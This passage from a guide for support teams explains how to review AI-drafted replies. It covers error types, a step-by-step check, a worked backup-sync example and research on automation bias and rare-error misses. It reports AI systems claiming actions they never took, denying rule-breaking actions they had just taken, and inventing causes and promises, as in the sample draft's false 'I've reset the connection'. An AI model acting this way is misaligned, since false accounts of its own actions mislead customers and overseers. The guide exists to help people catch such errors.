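| Altered command or value | The model rewords text that needs exact copying, or miscalculates | Usually none | Compare it with the page character by character, and redo any arithmetic |
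| Promise of an action nobody has taken | The model imitates old replies from staff | "I've reset", "we've refunded" | Look for the action in the account's log |
| Outdated source | The product changed and the page did not | Old screenshots or an old date, but sometimes none | Check recent product changes and try the steps |

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI systems update the documentation of open-source software, then audited 1,267 of the results. Of these, 36.6% misstated how something real behaves, 21.0% left out a prerequisite such as a permission or a version, and only 6.1% contained invented content. The rates for support replies may well differ, but a reviewer who looks only for invented features will probably miss most of the errors.

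One of the faulty updates concerned Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. According to its opening statement, Helm 4 uses a new method of applying changes by default for both installations and upgrades. The method is the default for new installations, but anything installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The update explained this correctly further down, but a reader who stopped at the opening statement would have been wrong about the default for software installed with Helm 3.

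Small distortions like this are easy to overlook. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a recheck of a public collection of RAG answers whose errors had already been marked. The recheck marked another 3,540 passages as faulty. About 39% of these were generalizations that went beyond the source, 25% had wrong numbers or logic, and 18% presented a guess as a fact. One of them listed 100 passengers and 5 crew as ill, but the source had reported 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total.

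A reply can be correct in other respects and still include an invented cause. In a simulated case in *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a company had mistakenly removed a service from a customer's plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed the case correctly but told the customer that the error happened "during an update", which nothing in the records supported. This did little harm because the service was already back, but an invented cause can do more harm in troubleshooting, where the cause usually determines the fix.

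*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer to a different question from the one asked. When asked for the facts of a woman's crime, the paper's system replied that a court had found her guilty of homicide and sentenced her to life in prison. This was accurate, but the answer should have said that she tampered with the brakes of her business partner's car. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a Korean financial service already in use.

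Leung and colleagues list sixteen types of error but leave out faults in the source documents. Comparing a draft with its source can't reveal those faults, so the worker has to compare the document with the product.

The only reliable way to check an AI's claims about its actions is against the record of what happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes AI systems that reported sending a message or completing a booking when they had done neither. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, found the opposite error when testing four AI models as assistants in a simulated bank. In 26% of the cases where a model broke one of the bank's rules, its message to the customer denied the action it had just taken. Anyone reading only the conversation would have counted those cases as correct refusals.

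### Errors in the text and omissions

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on lawyers' use of AI in New York's courts, Williams (2026) makes a useful distinction here between errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is present in the text, like an invented court case or a misquoted ruling, and a lawyer can check it against the record. An error of omission is something missing that should be in the text, such as a binding decision that the software never found. Nothing in the text points to the omission, and Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the work the software was supposed to do.

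Most of the errors in the table are errors of commission. A missing warning, a missing step and an unanswered second question are errors of omission.

Omitted warnings about cache folders seem to have led people to lose files. Google's Drive program for computers normally works in streaming mode, which keeps changes that have not synced yet in a local cache. Google warns that clearing the cache can lose them. On a Microsoft forum, HenryLewis (2024), in *Is it safe to remove DriveFS from Google Drive?*, asked about deleting a 12-gigabyte folder belonging to this program. Another user answered in April 2026 that it was safe because deleting the cache would not affect files in the cloud. The answer is right about files in the cloud but leaves out files that haven't got there yet, and a reader who didn't know about them would see nothing wrong with it. A help article from the consultancy Maven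 Wave told users to delete the same folder while reinstalling the program. One reader commented that this step destroys files still waiting to sync and that theirs were gone.

The danger also depends on a setting, because in Drive's other mode, mirroring, unsynced changes remain on the computer as ordinary files. To give a complete answer, support staff would have to ask which mode the customer uses, and rereading an incomplete answer would not show them that they need to ask.

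Williams's conclusion is a little too strong for routine support. A worker can notice a missing warning without writing the whole reply again, as long as they know beforehand that the reply needs one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found something similar with automated judges of AI-written medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The judges did little better than chance when asked whether a note was missing anything. They improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one, though the more sensitive version of this method still caught only 37% of the notes with an omission. The paper also cites a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors, perhaps because they already know what a note should contain. A new support worker may not know what a reply should contain, so a written list should help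 them most.

### The order of work

A support worker needs specific steps for checking a draft, because a general instruction to check everything is not enough. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently but did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required. One of its lawyers still filed documents containing invented material. The steps should be ordered so that the worker forms their own view of the problem before considering the answer in the draft.

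1. Read the ticket before the draft. Put the customer's question into one sentence and note the product version, the plan and anything the customer has already tried. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) warns that in troubleshooting, a plausible first diagnosis can anchor all later reasoning, and a draft supplies one immediately. GitLab's *AI Usage Recommendations*, written for support staff at a company that makes tools for programmers, tells them to do their own analysis before asking an AI what to tell a customer. If the problem itself is unclear, ask the customer about it first, as GitLab's *Working on tickets* advises.

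2. Note what a good answer must contain. Three or four points are usually enough, and each should be something the worker can tick off. "Explains the cache well" is too vague, but "warns that the folder may hold files" is clear. Write the list before reading the draft, because a list written afterwards will tend to match whatever the draft contains.

3. Open the cited page. Read all of it, including the title, since the passage that the model received may have lost its version number. Checking that the source exists is not enough. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) makes this point about legal work, where a real court case may not support the claim attached to it. Then search for a newer article, using different words from the customer's.

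4. Check each claim and the version. Go sentence by sentence, because one bad sentence can sit among several good ones. In the eight legal research systems tested in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), most errors were single unsupported claims in an otherwise sound answer. Copy commands, file paths and numbers from the page. GitLab warns its staff particularly about versions, dates and command options. Delete any sentence that you can't confirm.

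5. Try risky steps on a test machine. Use the customer's version and files that nobody needs. GitLab asks staff to test AI-written commands and scripts before giving them to a user. For a step that deletes something, put a few test files where the customer's files would be and see whether they survive. This can reveal a danger that no article mentions.

6. Look for what is missing. Go back to the list from step 2 and find the sentence in the draft that covers each point. Then read the instructions in order as if following them, and ask what the customer needs before each step and what they should do if it fails. In Liu and colleagues' audit, 45.5% of the AI-written updates lacked something the reader needed to finish the task, which made this the most common fault of all.

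7. Choose whether to send, edit, rewrite or escalate. Send the draft if every claim holds and nothing on the list is missing. Edit it if the main instruction is right and the faults are separate from it. If the diagnosis or the main instruction is wrong, rewrite the reply from the sources, because other sentences probably depend on the mistake. Escalate if you can't establish what is true.

Opening the whole page matters even when the draft includes an exact quotation. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Airbnb that gives support workers step-by-step guidance with supporting quotations. Its software rejects any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited article. In a test on 132 real cases, an automated judge rated 99.2% of the guidance as equivalent to guidance that experienced staff had approved. But the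 quotations alone were enough to reconstruct the right procedure in only 83.3% of cases. In the rest, mostly because the articles lacked the necessary text, a worker who read only the quotations could not have confirmed the whole procedure. A word-for-word check also doesn't check which version an article covers, so it would pass the version 4 advice to delete the cache folder.

When an answer depends on whether a refund period, trial period or warranty has expired, the number of days is worth counting separately. Customers in Huyut's simulated bank could withdraw from most loans within 14 days, and they gave the date of signing instead of how many days had passed. The models handled between 67% and 71% of these requests correctly, depending on the setup. Having the same model review each action did not help, plausibly because it made the same mistake twice. These were medium-sized models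 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so stronger ones probably do better, but counting the days on a calendar takes only a few seconds.

One serious fault should outweigh any number of good sentences in the decision to send a draft. Liu and colleagues treat some defects as critical, including an unsafe instruction, an invented feature and the omission of something essential to the reader's main task. They capped the score of any update with such a defect at 60 out of 100. A support team can be stricter and refuse to send any draft that still has a critical defect.

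PostHog's *Using AI to analyze customer issues*, a guide for staff at a company that makes analytics software, recommends keeping the AI's output separate from what a person has confirmed. Staff label the AI's text as unverified in internal notes and send the customer only a short summary of verified facts. The labels also help when a ticket passes to another worker, who can tell which statements someone has checked.

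### Which steps to skip, and when to ask a second person

The full procedure is too slow for every ticket. It takes 14 minutes in the backup example below. At that rate, checking the invented company's 1,000 weekly drafts would take about 233 hours, compared with 33 hours at the two minutes per draft assumed earlier.

For a low-risk ticket, such as a question about where to find a setting, the worker can skip the written list, the search for newer articles and the test machine. It's still worth reading the ticket first, checking the version and reading every instruction, which should take two minutes at most. Some password-reset replies may need no review.

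The worker should go back to the full procedure if any sentence in the draft tells the customer to delete, overwrite, reinstall or pay for something, or to change who can access an account. This applies even if the question looked ordinary.

A second person should look in these cases:

- The instruction could do permanent damage, and the worker can't test it.
- Two official sources disagree, or the product has changed since the article's last update.
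- The worker doubts that the person asking owns the account.
- The team plans to reuse the reply for many customers.

The second person should know the part of the product involved and should read the ticket before hearing the first worker's opinion, which can anchor their judgment just as a draft can. For tickets that need special expertise, GitLab advises pairing with an expert so that the first worker also learns.

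Staff can keep the customer informed while they check a draft. When a full answer will take a while, GitLab tells staff to send a brief reply explaining what they will do and when the customer can expect an update. This reply should contain no untested instructions.

Checking a draft properly sometimes takes more time than the draft saves. Williams lists a lawyer's choices when this happens, and most of them also apply to support. The worker can write the reply without AI, use the draft only for the parts that are easy to check, or do the full check anyway. The worker can also check what they can and accept the remaining risk, which is reasonable for a menu path but a bad idea when the unchecked part could destroy someone's files.

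### The backup draft, line by line

The customer whose program stopped syncing after the update to version 5 has sent a more detailed message. They have restarted the program twice. Yesterday they used it to import photos from a camera, then cleared the camera's memory card. They want to know how to get syncing to work again and whether the photos are safe.

The AI assistant's draft cites the article "Sync stopped after an update":

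> Sorry your files have stopped syncing! The update has damaged the program's cache. Close the program, delete the cache folder and start the program again. Syncing will resume within five minutes. You won't lose anything, because we keep deleted files for 90 days. You can also choose which folders to sync under Settings > Folders. I've reset the connection on our side too, so you're all set.

It has more errors than most drafts, so that it can illustrate most of the checks. The times below are invented.

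| Step | Minutes | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | 1 | Notes version 5, two restarts, and photos that may have no other copy |
| List what the answer needs | 1 | Writes "restart syncing in version 5", "where the photos are", "what not to delete" and "what to do if it fails" |
| Open the cited page | 2 | Sees "version 4" in the title, searches for "version 5 uploads" and finds two newer articles |
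| Check each claim | 3 | Compares every sentence with the articles and the account's log |
| Try the steps | 4 | Queues test files in version 5 and follows the newer instructions |
| Look for what is missing | 1 | Finds only a false answer about the photos, no warning, and nothing to do if the fix fails |
| Decide | 2 | Rewrites the reply, because its main instruction is dangerous |

Checking the claims gives these results:

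| Line in the draft | What the worker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry your files have stopped syncing!" | Matches the ticket | Keep |
| "The update has damaged the program's cache." | Neither the article nor the ticket supports this diagnosis | Remove |
| "Close the program, delete the cache folder and start the program again." | The advice is for version 4. In version 5, the folder holds files waiting to upload, and the draft has no warning about them | Remove and warn against it |
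| "Syncing will resume within five minutes." | No article gives a time, so the model invented the promise | Remove |
| "You won't lose anything, because we keep deleted files for 90 days." | The real period is 30 days, and it covers only files that have reached the company's servers | Remove |
| "You can also choose which folders to sync under Settings > Folders." | True, but the customer didn't ask about it | Remove |
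| "I've reset the connection on our side too, so you're all set." | The log shows no reset | Remove |

The sentence about deleted files may be the most harmful after the instruction itself, because it would reassure a customer who had sensibly hesitated. It also contains two errors, and a worker who only corrected 90 days to 30 would have left the more serious one in place.

The article "Where version 5 keeps files waiting to upload" describes the folder, and "Restarting stalled uploads in version 5" has the fix. On the test computer, the worker pauses the uploads, follows the fix and sees the test files arrive on the company's servers. The test shows that the menu exists in version 5 and that following the steps didn't delete the test files. It can't prove that the fix will work for the customer, because it doesn't reproduce the customer's fault.

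The corrected reply is:

> I'm sorry your files have stopped syncing. Please don't uninstall the program or delete or move any of its folders, because the cache folder may hold your only copy of your photos. Version 5 keeps imported photos there until they upload, so yours should still be there, but I can't see that folder from here. To restart the uploads, open Settings > Sync and choose "Resume uploads". Keep the program open until "Waiting to upload" shows 0, then check that you can see the photos when you log in to our website. If the number hasn't gone down after 30 minutes, leave everything as it is and send us the full version number and any error message. A colleague who works on uploads will then help you.

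The warning comes first because a customer may start clicking before reading to the end. Google gave similar advice in November 2023, when files went missing from its Drive program. According to Android Authority's *Google confirms reason for missing Google Drive files* (2023), the company told users not to delete or move the program's data folder, and suggested copying it if they had enough space. The worker chose not to suggest copying the folder because a customer who is unsure of the steps might move it by mistake.

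At the invented company's rate of 45 cents a minute, this review cost $6.30. On the earlier figures for tickets about lost data, the full procedure is cheaper than paying a skilled worker $18 to write the reply only if it catches more than about 71% of faulty drafts. At a catch rate of 90%, the total would be $10.30 per ticket. At 50%, it would be $26.30, compared with $20.90 for the two-minute review.

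## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps

A person who reviews AI drafts can improve them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, describe a test on 21 questions about eye disease in which specialists working with GPT-4 gave better answers overall than specialists or AI alone. But a reviewer can also read a draft, feel sure of it and still send an error, so approval alone doesn't make a draft safe. How much the backup company gains from review depends on the share of errors its reviewers catch.

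### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount anything that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may do this because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the machine is more likely to be right than they are.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These exact figures won't carry over to the backup company, because its drafts are wrong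 far less often and its workers read text rather than scans.

Wrong advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their normal level. The review also reports that junior staff agree with wrong AI output more often. This is a problem for support teams because new workers gain the most from AI drafts.

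The results with language models are milder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing its two most likely answers made people much more accurate on the 46, but neither helped nor hurt their accuracy significantly on the 76.

Reviewers can also check a lot and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but their checks often could not have exposed the hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though how often they found the defect varied widely. A support worker could make the same mistake with the version 4 advice to delete the cache folder. If the worker tried it on a test computer with no files waiting to upload,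 syncing would restart, no files would be lost, and the draft would seem correct.

### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring means that people's answers tend to stay close to the first answer they see, even if they edit it. In one study in Hu and colleagues' review, six cancer doctors answered 100 invented patient messages, and their replies were more alike when they had AI drafts. This is good when the draft is right, but about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, and several doctors could make the same mistake by relying on one of those.

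Other evidence points against a strong effect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. Copying it should have made their notes look different from other doctors' notes, but an algorithm trained to tell the two groups apart did little better than chance. However, the specialists could examine and question the patient, while a support worker often has only the ticket and the draft.

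### Time pressure

The evidence from Alibaba on busy support workers was mixed, but a simple model shows how much time could matter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. If the backup company's reviewers catch half of all errors in two minutes, κ is about 2.9 minutes. Cutting the review to one minute would lower the catch rate to 29%, so about 28 of the 40 faulty drafts would go out each week instead of 20. With four minutes, the catch rate would be 75% and 10 would go out.

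The formula assumes the reviewer is looking in the right place. A reviewer who never opens the help page could reread the draft for an hour without learning that the page is for version 4.

Lijo also imagines two analysts checking the same AI-written brief. One spends 34 minutes and corrects two wrong figures, while the other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. A team that measures only speed would reward the second analyst.

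### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a classic experiment cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that radiologists and airport security staff show much the same pattern as novices. The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target, though their ability to recognize one barely changes. A reviewer on a support team would then approve a slightly odd draft because the last 50 were fine.

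Searching for longer may not prevent this. In *No stone unturned*, people turned virtual cubes to look for a letter on the cubes' sides. They missed more of the rare targets even though they searched for just as long.

Nearly all of this research uses images. *Hacking The Human* applies the idea to an email task, which is closer to reading drafts, and considers whether attackers could exploit the effect. The effect seems likely to apply to support replies too, but the percentages may well differ.

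Suppose the backup company switches to a better model and the number of faulty drafts falls from 40 a week to 10. If reviewers still caught half of them, 5 would go out. But if the catch rate fell to 20% because errors had become so rare, 8 would go out. (The catch rates are invented.)

| Faulty drafts a week | Catch rate | Caught | Sent to customers | Review cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
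| 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 | $45 |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | $450 |

With the better model, the company would send only 10 faulty replies even if it stopped reviewing drafts. But review now costs ten times as much for each error it catches, so reviewing every draft makes sense only if the average error costs more than $450.

Reviewers may also check less because they know the AI has improved. In Lijo's model, a worker who correctly weighs checking time against the harm of a missed error lets through the same number of faulty drafts per thousand however good the AI is, until it is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. If the backup company's reviewers worked like this, they would send 20 faulty replies a week whether the AI produced 40, 30 or 25 faulty drafts, so the improvement would only save them time.

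Reviewers miss more errors when they overestimate the AI's accuracy. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. When told that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The effect may be weaker in people, since the AI reviewer tended to check either everything or almost nothing.

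### Long and confident replies

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge an answer just by reading it. They showed 301 people 40 language-model answers each and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the wording of the answers didn't convey.

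Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Wording also strongly affected trust. People trusted answers that began with "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least.

The researchers then worked out what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the ratings where it already did. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

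Most participants didn't know the subjects well, and those judging short answers were told not to look anything up. The results therefore apply to reviewers who only read the draft, or to customers who receive it. A worker who opens the source should do better. The models are also old, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging fluent text since.

The backup company could easily improve its drafts by making them shorter. Reviewers can check a reply with three necessary sentences faster than one with eight, and they won't be falsely reassured by its length.

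### What doctors do with AI drafts

Doctors' replies to patients are the closest well-studied comparison. Patients write through a hospital's website, software drafts an answer, and a doctor or nurse decides what to send.

Reviewers often don't use the draft. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, overall use ranged from 12% to 20%, though in one trial it later rose to 36%. Staff in that trial sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply, which gave staff more to read.

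Time savings are small or uncertain. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts cut response times at NYU by about 7%, or 20 seconds, but that reviewing and editing could offset some of that. In another trial, covered in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their messages were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 35 studies of AI drafts, almost every draft needed editing and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their workload was lighter.

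*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimates how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients need. The researchers gathered 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, used about 144,000 to train models, and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. An automated judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what someone would have to add or delete, so no clinician edited the drafts.

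By this measure, the best models would cut editing by 25% to 26%, about the same as using one clinician's reply as a draft for another (24%). Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians rather than errors by the AI.

The drafts' omissions are more worrying. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of content. The ordinary models are three small models without special training, and the adapted models are the same three after training on examples built around what clinicians want in a reply.

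| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Ordinary models | Adapted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The ordinary models gave an opinion where a clinician would often have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and felt constantly sick. The AI's draft suggested the drug might require changes to her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

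Newer systems seem to write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages. They preferred the drafts from two models that a hospital ran itself to those from Epic, a large maker of medical-records software, and thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing. But they still had occasional concerns about the medical advice, and the study concludes that a person has to review every reply.

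The finding about missing questions is probably the most useful one for technical support. A draft that gives steps for restarting syncing but leaves out the question about which version is installed has the same fault as the advice about diet. This is another reason for reviewers to list what an answer needs before they read the draft.

The amount of editing is a poorer guide. Two doctors can answer the same message differently and both be right, but a support answer is wrong if it gives a menu path that doesn't exist. Doctors also rewrite most of what they use, while Alibaba's workers sent most of the suggestions they used unedited, so support teams can't count on the same scrutiny. Most of the studies in the two reviews used models that are now several generations old. Support workers have the big advantage of being able to try a fix on a test computer before anyone else depends on it.

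### Answering before seeing the draft

Earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Deciding first should help with both automation bias and anchoring, because the worker has an independent answer to compare with the draft.

Reading the ticket and listing what the answer needed took two minutes in the worked example of a full review. Doing this for all 1,000 drafts would take 33 hours a week and cost $900, as much as the company already spends on review. Doing it for 100 high-risk tickets would cost $90. The software could hide the draft on those tickets until the worker has typed a short list of what the answer needs.

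This won't supply knowledge the worker lacks. Someone who learned the product on version 4 might write "delete the cache folder" on the list and then take the same step in the draft as confirmation.

### Marking doubtful claims

Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that a draft should mark where the model's confidence is low. The marks take little time to read and direct reviewers to particular sentences. But they work only if the model's confidence is low where it makes errors. When a model copies outdated advice from an official page, its confidence may be high, and the missing mark could make the reviewer less careful.

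*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a more ambitious version of this idea, a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A team should therefore test whether any marks help reviewers catch more errors, because reviewers may like the marks either way.

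It may be simpler to tell reviewers how often the AI is wrong on each type of ticket. At the backup company, it is wrong on 8% of lost-data tickets and 0.5% of password resets. Sharing these rates takes almost no effort once someone has measured them, and it should prevent some of the kind of overconfidence seen in Lijo's experiment.

### Citations that are quick to check

Explanations of an AI's answer can make people rely on it more, even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. The same probably applies to citations. Naming a 20-page manual mostly makes a draft look well researched, but a reviewer can check a draft in seconds if it links to the right paragraph and gives the article's title and version.

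In Lijo's model, easier checking is one of the few changes that make the final work both faster and more accurate. If better links halved the average time to find an error, a two-minute review at the backup company would catch 75% of faulty drafts instead of 50%, and 10 faulty drafts a week would go out instead of 20. These figures are calculated, not measured, but the change requires little more than some software work and good labels on the articles.

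### Planted errors

Many countries require airport scanners to insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then tell the operator that the image was a test. A support team could do the same with faulty drafts.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added images that all contained a T, and gave feedback on those, the students missed fewer of the Ts in the ordinary images. They still rarely reported a T that wasn't there, and they took about 8% longer on images without one.

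The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When people searched for two targets, T and O, they improved more on the letter the researchers planted more often. If the backup company planted only misspelled menu names, its workers would probably get better at finding those but still fail to notice when a warning was missing. It should plant drafts with the wrong version, a missing precondition or a false promise.

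The experiment used one planted image for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, the company would need 200 test drafts a week, which would take almost seven hours to review and cost $180, plus the time to write them. Fewer test drafts might be enough to measure the catch rate but might not improve it. The company also has to make sure no planted error can reach a customer, for example by attaching each test draft to a fake ticket.

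Caruso and colleagues describe evidence that feedback after every item can strengthen the prevalence effect, because most of it confirms that there was nothing to find. It is probably better to give feedback only on the planted drafts. Some researchers have reduced misses by falsely telling people that they had overlooked targets. But exaggerated feedback can also make people report too many targets, and a manager who tries it will lose the team's trust.

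### Fewer drafts, with more time for each

Lower quotas give workers time to open sources and test steps. If the formula for checking time holds, doubling the backup company's review time to four minutes would catch 10 more errors a week for another $900, or $90 per error. But extra time does little if workers spend it rereading. Experiments that made people wait before answering have had mixed results on whether waiting reduces the prevalence effect.

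The company can get some of the benefit without adding review time if it stops reviewing drafts where an error does little harm. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 drafts are about password resets, and 2 of those are faulty. If workers skipped those 400, they could spend 3.3 minutes on each of the other 600 in the same total time. By the same formula, they would catch 68% of the remaining 38 errors. About 14 faulty replies would then go out instead of 20, including the two about passwords. Errors would also be more common in the drafts that people still read, at about one in 16 instead of one in 25.

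### Rotation and second readers

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common or rare targets and attributed most misses of the rare ones to wandering attention. Workers might therefore catch more errors if they reviewed drafts for an hour and then did something else, but the study is only indirect evidence for rotation. Rotation would also lose some time at each switch and require training more people to review. Alternating review with writing replies from scratch would at least keep workers in practice at answering without a draft.

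A second reader is more expensive, and Becker and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether adding one reduces the prevalence effect. If two workers at the backup company each caught half of the errors independently, only 10 of the 40 would get through. But they would see the same draft and help page, so they would tend to miss the same errors unless one knew that part of the product well.

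## Automatic checks and measuring the errors that remain

Software can check every draft in seconds and doesn't get tired. But it raises false alarms and misses some kinds of error entirely, so a team also has to measure how many wrong answers still reach customers.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

The usual method starts by splitting the draft into claims, or single factual statements. For each claim, the software finds the closest text in the passages the model used to write the draft. An automated judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's reply, then estimates how likely the text is to support the claim. If the estimate is too low, the software can flag the claim for a support worker, delete it, replace it with a sentence from the source, or have a model rewrite it.

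In the faulty backup draft from the worked review, this check would probably flag the promise that syncing will resume within five minutes, the 90-day period for deleted files and the claim that the update damaged the cache. It would pass the instruction to delete the cache folder, because the version 4 page supports it. It would also not catch the missing warning, because it checks only what the draft contains.

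Automatic deletion could even make a reply more dangerous. A strict checker might remove the backup company's standard request not to delete or move the program's folders, because no article supports it. The company should add this request after the check.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared the three kinds of repair on a public collection of RAG answers in which people had marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as faulty, and 81% of those were. The researchers split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model scored 3,014 of them as unsupported.

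One claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it removed only the date. If a rewrite failed a second check, the software tried a sentence from the source instead, and if that also failed, it deleted the claim.

Three automated judges from different model families graded each answer before and after repair. The last three columns, one per judge, show the percentage-point drop in the share of answers with unsupported content.

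| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

The measured benefit of rewriting therefore ranged from 1.5 to 28.4 points, depending on which judge graded the same answers. Gemma flagged unsupported content in more than 94% of answers whatever the repair, including almost all of those that people had marked as clean, so it could hardly detect an improvement. The other two judges also faulted about three quarters of the clean answers. All three ranked the repairs in the same order, which is decent evidence that deletion removes the most unsupported content and keeps the least text, but the size of the benefit is unknown. The judges were 2024 models that had not been tuned for the task, and newer ones may agree more closely.

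The software also edited 83.5% of the answers that didn't need repair, because only about 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with an error that people had marked. It still caught 86% of the marked errors. In one repair, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful. In technical support, deleting a claim could remove a step from the middle of a procedure. It seems safer to flag the claim for a worker in draft mode and hand the whole ticket to a person in automatic mode.

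### What 128 flags mean for review

Suppose the backup company runs its 1,000 weekly drafts through a checker that catches 80% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones (both rates are invented). It flags 32 of the 40 faulty drafts and 96 of the 960 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

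Three out of four flags are false alarms, even though the checker is right about almost 90% of drafts. There are 24 sound drafts for every faulty one, so flagging a small share of the sound drafts produces more flags than catching a large share of the faulty ones.

If workers gave only the flagged drafts a two-minute review, they would spend just over four hours a week instead of 33. But if they caught half the faulty drafts they reviewed, they would miss 16 of the 32 that the checker flagged. With the 8 that the checker missed, 24 faulty drafts would go out, compared with 20 when workers review everything.

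The company would do better to spend most of the saved time on the flagged drafts. Giving all 128 the full 14-minute procedure would take about 30 hours and cost $806, slightly less than the $900 it spends now. If reviewers caught 90% of the faulty drafts among them, about 11 faulty drafts would still go out, including the 8 that weren't flagged. Reviewers may also stay more alert when one draft in four is faulty instead of one in 25, though they could start dismissing flags if most turn out to be false.

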